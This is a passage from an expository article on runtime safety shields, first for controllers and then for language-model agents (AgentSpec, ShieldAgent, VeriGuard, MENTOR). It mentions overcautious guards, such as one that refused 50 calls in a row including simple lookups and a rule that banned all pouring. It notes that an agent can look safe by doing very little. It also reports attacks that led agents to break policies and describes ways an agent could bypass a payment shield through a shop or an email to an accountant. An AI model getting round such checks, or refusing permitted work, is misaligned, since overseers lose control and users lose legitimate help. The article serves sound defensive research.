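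In the fog example, the wrong answer of 0.002 fails the check because 0.001 + 0.998 × 0.002 is about 0.003, which is more than 0.002. The value 0.51 passes because 0.001 + 0.998 × 0.51 = 0.50998, which is less than 0.51. The checker needs one pass through the table and uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The check works whether the table came from value iteration, another algorithm or a guess.

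For a safety game, the winning region is the certificate. A short program checks that the region contains the starting state and no unsafe state, and that every state in it has a command whose possible successors are all in the region. This does not prove that the region is as large as possible, but a missing state only makes the shield stricter, which reduces performance rather than safety.

Bloem and colleagues could check the finished circuit with the model checker VIS. For the highway and farm road crossing, the synthesis program produced a circuit with 6 memory cells, and a second program simplified it to 5 memory cells and 41 gates. With 32 possible states and 8 combinations of the three inputs, the simplified circuit has at most 256 cases to check. Checking this version also catches errors made by the simplifying program. Some of the 2015 shields had 18 memory cells and so up to 262,144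 states, which is still few for a model checker.

### The guarantees of Tempest

Tempest computes shields for systems that involve chance, so researchers who want a probabilistic shield do not have to program these algorithms themselves. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) connects Tempest to the standard Python tools for training controllers through the library TempestPy. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold, and TempestPy returns a preemptive or post-posed shield.

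Tempest now uses numerically sound algorithms by default, so a risk of 50% should not appear in the table as 0.2%. It already had these algorithms for MDPs, and the 2026 version adds them for games in which other players may act as opponents.

But the shield applies the threshold to each command separately, assuming that the safest commands will follow, so risks can still add up as they did on the drone's three legs. One example in the paper limits the risk over the next 15 steps to 5%, and this limit restarts at every step. If no command meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones, however dangerous they are. The phrase "provably enforces the specified safety threshold" therefore describes the test for a single command, not the total risk of a run.

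The experiments are consistent with this. In one task, a robot had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, and the shields used thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. They prevented most accidents, but a few still happened during training. In a second task, the robot had to avoid an opponent, and the threshold was zero. Risks of zero add up to zero, so this shield gives the full classical guarantee. The trained robot persistently avoided the opponent.

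The user also has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. If that function swaps two coordinates, the shield looks up the wrong state and may allow a fatal command, even though every number in its table is correct. TempestPy avoids this step for a family of grid worlds by generating the model directly from the environment. For any other task, the user must also trust the translation function.

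### From the proof to machine code

Proofs about shields usually treat speeds and distances as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds them. Suppose the shield for the car near the cliff accepts a command only if the next state satisfies 2d − v² ≥ 0, where d is the distance to the edge and v is the speed. If the computer predicts d = 8 and v = 4, the result is exactly 0. But if each value could be off by up to 0.05, the true result could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the car may be unable to stop before the edge.

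Interval arithmetic solves this by calculating with a lower and an upper bound for every number. The shield accepts the command only if the lower bound of the result is at least 0. Here the lower bound is negative, so the shield brakes.

VeriPhy, a set of tools that Bohrer, Tan and colleagues presented in 2018, turns a safety proof into machine code through a series of verified steps, one of which uses interval arithmetic. The engineer first models the plant and a set of permitted commands, and proves with a theorem prover that every permitted command is safe. VeriPhy derives two run-time checks from this proof. One tests whether the controller's command is permitted, and the other whether the plant is moving as the model predicts. VeriPhy then replaces real numbers with intervals of machine integers, so a check can return "true", "false" or "unknown", and the system treats "unknown" as a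 failure. If the controller's command fails its check, the program sends a safe fallback command. A verified compiler translates the checks into machine code.

Each stage has a proof that it preserves the safety result of the one before, so the proofs reveal any programming error between the mathematics and the machine code. The researchers ran the machine code on an ordinary small robot. The proofs cover what the program computes, but not how long the computation takes, the sensor and motor drivers, or the hardware.

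### Late answers and bypassed commands

At speed 4, a car travels 0.4 units in a tenth of a second. If the shield may respond a tenth of a second late, it must reserve that extra distance. The designer therefore needs to know the longest possible delay, which can't be determined from an average rate such as 700 choices per second.

Looking up a command in a finished table takes little time. Online shielding, which analyzes only the next few steps during operation, takes a less predictable amount of time. The program uses the time between decisions to work out which states the system could reach soon and to calculate the risks of the commands in those states. If the system reaches a state before the calculation finishes, it needs a command already known to be safe. Könighofer and colleagues tested online shielding on a two-player version of the video game *Snake*, which has so many possible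 positions that a complete table would take a lot of computation.

The Black-Box Simplex design of Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2022) always keeps such a command ready. An ordinary Simplex design needs a verified backup controller. Here, neither the main controller nor the backup has to be verified, because the system checks a specific plan at every step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
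2. The backup controller proposes a sequence of commands to follow it, ending in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely.
3. A checker calculates whether the command and the sequence together are safe.
4. If they are, the system carries out the command and stores the sequence. If not, it carries out the next command of the sequence it stored earlier.

Suppose the car is 8 units from the edge at speed 3. Its stored plan is to brake until it stops, which takes 4.5 units. The main controller proposes to accelerate at a rate of 1 for one second. The car would then be 4.5 units from the edge at speed 4 and would need 8 units to stop. No backup plan can pass the check, so the system follows the stored plan and brakes.

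The system always either has a newly checked plan or is following an older one, so it stays safe as long as it starts with a safe plan. A backup controller that proposes bad plans makes the system brake too often but cannot make it crash. A designer can also treat a late answer as a rejection, because the stored plan is still valid. The researchers used the design to coordinate groups of robots and to prevent collisions between simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the controllers sometimes proposed unsafe commands.

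The guarantee does not hold if a command can reach the plant without passing through the shield. Designers usually prevent this by connecting the motors only to the shield's output. They also run the shield on its own processor, so that the controller cannot overwrite the shield's memory or use up its computing time.

### The size of the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. A shield moves the controller out of the trusted base but adds components of its own. The specification, the model and the sensors belong to it in every design below:

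| Design | May contain errors | Must also be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Table with a certificate | Controller, synthesis program | Certificate checker, lookup program |
| Shield from sampled transitions | Controller | Sampled transitions, synthesis program, lookup program |
| Online shielding | Controller | The whole risk calculation and its timing |
| VeriPhy | Controller | Core of the theorem provers, drivers, hardware |
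| Black-Box Simplex | Controller, backup controller | Plan checker, stored plan, switch |

The advantage is clearest for the traffic-light circuit, whose 41 gates are far easier to check than a neural network. A model checker can examine every case. For this reason, Bloem and colleagues suggest certifying only the shield or the synthesis procedure. The shield remains valid when an engineer replaces the controller, so it doesn't need to be checked again.

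Size alone is a poor guide to how easy something is to check, though. Heck and colleagues' shields can take up hundreds of megabytes, while the traffic-light network of 2019 takes up about three. The shields are still easier to check, because a program can calculate their worst total risk from the stored choices and the model. Nobody can check a network's weights one by one, because no single weight is right or wrong on its own.

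With online shielding, the trusted base can be larger than the controller. An entire risk-calculating program has to work correctly and on time during operation, and an engineer cannot check all its answers in advance. A shield based on a learned model, like the one for the satellite, requires trust in a second neural network. For a small controller that a tool can verify in seconds, a shield may add more code to the trusted base than it removes. The two-number formula that balances a pendulum is an extreme case, because an engineer can verify it directly and run it without a shield.

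## Shields around language-model agents

A language model becomes a controller once a program carries out its requests. The model writes a tool call with a tool's name and arguments, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. The program runs the call and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next call. Developers call this arrangement an agent. The tool call is the command, and the plant is everything the tools can reach, including files, bank accounts, websites and the people who read the agent's emails.

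Training can make harmful tool calls rarer, but language models are probabilistic, so it cannot guarantee that an agent will never break a particular rule, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out. Several groups have therefore put a checker between the model and its tools, and some of them call it a shield. A shield in the strict sense looks ahead, can replace a bad command with a safe one, and comes with a proof that covers every controller. Most of these checkers lack at least one of these properties.

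### Fixed rules on tool calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is any transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the task, run an action that the rule's author chose in advance, or ask the language model to reconsider. Only the action chosen in advance resembles a shield's replacement command, and asking the model to reconsider returns the decision to the black box.

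AgentSpec does not compute the later consequences of a call. If a call is harmless now but makes a later violation unavoidable, the rule author has to notice this and write a rule for it.

The largest test gave a coding agent 750 instructions to write risky code, 30 in each of 25 categories, with one handwritten rule per category. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report a rate above 90%, which fits these figures if two categories are left out because the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw. The researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. In a simulated household, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which let the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to wet, covered 96 risky scenarios. The checks took a few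 milliseconds, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the coding agent.

The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests covered, so the results show that the rules work on known dangers. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules, its rules caught 71% of the hazards. One banned all pouring, even onto houseplants, and another failed to prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on the stove.

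### Checks that rely on another language model

A shield can enforce a payment limit exactly, because a program only has to compare two numbers. No exact test exists for whether an email reveals confidential information, so designers often use a language model to judge that. The judge is then a black box too, like the agent it checks. If it catches 99% of harmful emails and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful emails gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

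*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses language models at almost every stage. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents, such as a company handbook, and translates them into temporal logic, a notation for the order of events. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and works out which of their conditions are true, partly by asking other models. A program then uses those answers to check each rule exactly.

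But breaking a rule does not always block the action. Each rule r has a learned weight θᵣ, and the probability of a situation is proportional to exp(Σθᵣ), summed over the rules it satisfies. ShieldAgent allows an action if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε.

Suppose an action breaks one rule of weight θ and changes nothing else. If the only two possibilities are taking the action and not taking it, the difference is −tanh(θ/2), which is about −0.10 for θ = 0.2 and −0.76 for θ = 2. With a threshold of ε = −0.15, the guard would allow the violation at θ = 0.2 and block it at θ = 2. Chen and colleagues weighted the rules because some extracted rules are wrong, and strictly enforcing all of them would block too many good actions.

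The ShieldAgent paper tests its guard on recorded runs in six web environments, where two kinds of attack had led an agent to break policies. The guard classified about 91% of the runs correctly, raised false alarms on 4.8%, and took more than 30 seconds per run. When it gave live feedback to an agent working in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half of the completed tasks still broke a rule.

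*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a request, such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses", into a short Python function and a list of conditions the function must meet. After a round of tests, a verification tool called Nagini tries to prove that the function's output meets the required postconditions whenever its input meets the stated preconditions. If the proof fails, the language model revises the code.

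At run time, however, another language model reads the agent's text and fills in the function's inputs. In one example from the code-writing model's instructions, the text gives an email address for one recipient but names the other only as "Dona Jhonson". The expected output includes "dona@example.com", which appears nowhere in the text. If such a guess is wrong, the function will approve the wrong list of recipients even though it works as proven. Miculicich and colleagues also say that users must check the generated conditions themselves, because a language model may misstate what the users want.

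On a benchmark of attacks against agents, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero. A plain language-model judge also reduced it to zero, and VeriGuard's rate was already zero before the researchers added the formal proof. However, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% with the judge. When the guard responded to a violation only by telling the agent to make a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded, because the agent could ignore the advice. No attacks succeeded when the guard also blocked the suspicious tool call.

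### A game computed from a manual

The closest system to a shield in the strict sense comes from some of the researchers behind the STAR shields. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, start from a written manual, such as a company's rules for business travel, and proceed in four steps:

1. One language model translates the manual into formal rules, a second writes test runs and labels them as compliant or not, and a third settles disagreements between them.
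2. A program turns the rules about the order of events into a game. The agent chooses tool calls, and the environment chooses their results.
3. The program marks every call that breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, as well as the calls that bring the task closer to completion.
4. During operation, the shield follows the game and blocks the marked calls. A solver checks the arguments of each call, and a language model converts results written in ordinary language into labels such as "500 km or more".

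In one example, the manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 km. It allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the shield refuses and suggests checking it first. The distance is 700 km, so a flight is permitted. If the agent then requests business class without an urgent reason, the shield suggests the same flight in economy. The shield also refuses to let the agent end the task before a booking has succeeded, but only up to a limit, which was 25 tool calls in one benchmark, so completion is not guaranteed.

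MENTOR suggests a replacement but leaves it to the agent to issue the call. Waiting for the agent would make the correction useless for a car near a cliff, but most software tasks can tolerate the delay. With open-weight models, the shield can also act earlier, like a preemptive shield. It adjusts the model's output probabilities much as a STAR does, ruling out text that could only lead to a forbidden tool name and favoring calls that make progress. It still checks the finished call, because two arguments can each be acceptable alone but wrong together.

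A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it in all five runs. MENTOR raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini on airline tasks from 34% to 61%, and that of a small Llama model on banking tasks from 0% to 76%. MENTOR's suggestions seem to matter a great deal. On a similar business-class request, AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs without offering an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight. A guard with a language-model judge misread another manual and refused 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups.

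The game guarantees that no agent can get a marked call past MENTOR's shield, except the call that ends the task, which the shield stops blocking once it reaches its limit. But the guarantee only concerns the formal rules and the labels, and language models produce both. Anand and colleagues state that their translation method does not guarantee correctness, and compliance dropped when they used weaker models for it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that Agent-C, which uses a solver to check rules about the order of calls, raised conformance from 80.56% to 100% for agents that use closed frontier models. Such a result is possible when the rules are already formal, but it does not show that they are the right rules.

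### Language models that predict consequences

Other guards use a language model to predict an action's consequences. *SafePred* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, and its failure analysis concludes that such guards are limited by the quality of their reasoning and safety policy. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead models the agent's behavior as a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state. This is closer to the probabilistic shields described earlier, but the chain describes a particular agent, so the guard is no longer independent of the controller.

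*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictive guardrails on four agents. On office-style digital tasks, giving the agents optional access to predictions lowered two agents' safety scores. A guard that used predictions to block actions raised all four scores, but used 6.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. On household tasks, the blocking guard increased the share of tasks confirmed as both safe and successful for one agent and reduced it for the other three.

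Zhao and colleagues also fed false predictions to the blocking guard. When they inverted the predictions for one agent, its safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent can look safe because it does very little. They also found that many models missed more risks when they had to predict further ahead. Overall accuracy could still stay high because most actions are harmless and easy to classify.

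The table compares the systems:

| System | Looks ahead | Alternative to a blocked call | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | No | An action prepared by the rule's author | No proof |
| ShieldAgent | No | Feedback to the agent | Each rule, given the models' answers |
| VeriGuard | No | A request for a new plan | The policy code, but not its inputs |
| MENTOR | Yes, by solving a game | A specific permitted call | The formal rules except task completion, given correct labels |
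| SafePred | Yes, by a model's prediction | A request for a revised action | No proof |

### An agent that sends email and makes payments

Suppose an office agent reads invoices, pays them and answers email. It may pay only accounts on an approved list, and at most $1,000 a day. The shield stores the total s already paid today and allows a payment of a dollars to an approved account if s + a ≤ 1,000. If the agent has paid $900 and requests another $150, the shield refuses. The nearest permitted payment would be $100, but paying part of a bill could cause new problems, so a refusal with an explanation is better.

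Suppose the agent must also pay $600 in rent by the end of the day. A checker that uses only the current total would allow an optional $500 payment in the morning, after which the agent could no longer pay the rent within the limit. A look-ahead shield reserves the rent and allows an optional payment only if s + a + 600 ≤ 1,000. If the bank does not confirm a payment, the shield can keep spending within the limit by counting the payment as made unless it is shown to have failed.

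The five premises of a shield's guarantee are much easier to meet for payments than for emails:

| Premise | Payments | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Every command passes through the shield | Yes, if only the shield can log in to the bank | Yes, if only the shield can reach the mail server |
| The shield can observe what makes a command harmful | Yes, for the account and the amount | Yes for recipients, but often no for the text |
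| The model covers everything the plant can do | Yes, for a running total of the agent's payments | No, because it would have to cover the readers |
| A safe alternative exists | Usually, unless a bill is due | Usually, unless silence does harm |
| The running shield matches its design | Easy to check in a few lines of code | Easy for an address list, hard for a language-model judge |

Even intercepting an agent's actions takes some care, because the agent may have several ways to cause the same effect. An agent with a web browser may be able to pay through a shop that stores the company's card details. It could also email the accountant and ask for a transfer. The payment shield would not intercept that transfer, although the agent caused it.

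The text of an email is even harder for a shield to check. The sentence "Our bank details have changed" is useful if true but can cost money if false, and the shield can't tell which it is from the email alone. It would need a reliable record of the company's accounts. For a promise, an insult or a piece of bad advice, there may be no record to check against.

In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) try to turn such judgments into numerical rules. In one example, a program estimates a user's frustration at 0.82 and the empathy of a proposed reply at 0.21. The rule requires empathy of at least 0.50 when frustration is high, so the system rejects the reply and asks for another. The researchers have used the approach for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming students in schools. They borrow the mathematics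 of robot safety, and their definition of an admissible action matches a shield's. But they acknowledge that their system gives no absolute formal guarantee, because it has to estimate the state of a conversation and social norms are hard to define in measurable terms.

A cautious model of people, one that covers everything a reader might do, would have to include readers who misunderstand a polite reply and make a terrible decision. If the specification forbids that outcome, no email is safe to send. The designer must then either assume that people react reasonably, which nobody can prove, or limit the specification to things like recipients and attachments. A limited specification still prevents some serious mistakes, such as sending a salary list outside the company.

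### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a way to get guarantees for far more capable systems. It combines a mathematical world model of how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, which people can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This proof may take the form of a limit on the probability of harm. The three components correspond to a shield's abstraction, specification and certificate. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program based on this idea.

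Supporters argue that testing alone cannot rule out rare disasters, and that society already demands quantified safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. They also expect AI to do much of the work of writing models and proofs, which a small trusted program can then check. MENTOR modestly supports this division of labor, because language models translate a manual once and an ordinary program then enforces the result for every task.

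Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate models and specifications. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof gives strong guarantees only about symbols, and that the threats people fear most are too complex to model physically. Better proof-finding programs do not resolve this objection, because a correct proof about a poor model still guarantees little about the world.

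Learned world models might fill the gap, but *Towards Safe World Models* warns that accurate predictions alone do not guarantee safety. A planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, so it tends to favor those where the model is too optimistic. A model trained to predict rewards may also omit details that matter only for safety. The model's average error on ordinary cases can therefore be much lower than its error on the actions the planner picks. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest the same for language models.

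The disagreement is smaller for systems with well-understood physics. An electricity grid has known equations and measurable limits, so a world model and a specification are realistic goals. Success on a grid would be weak evidence that the same could be done for an agent with an email account, because the effect of an email depends on what its readers believe and decide.
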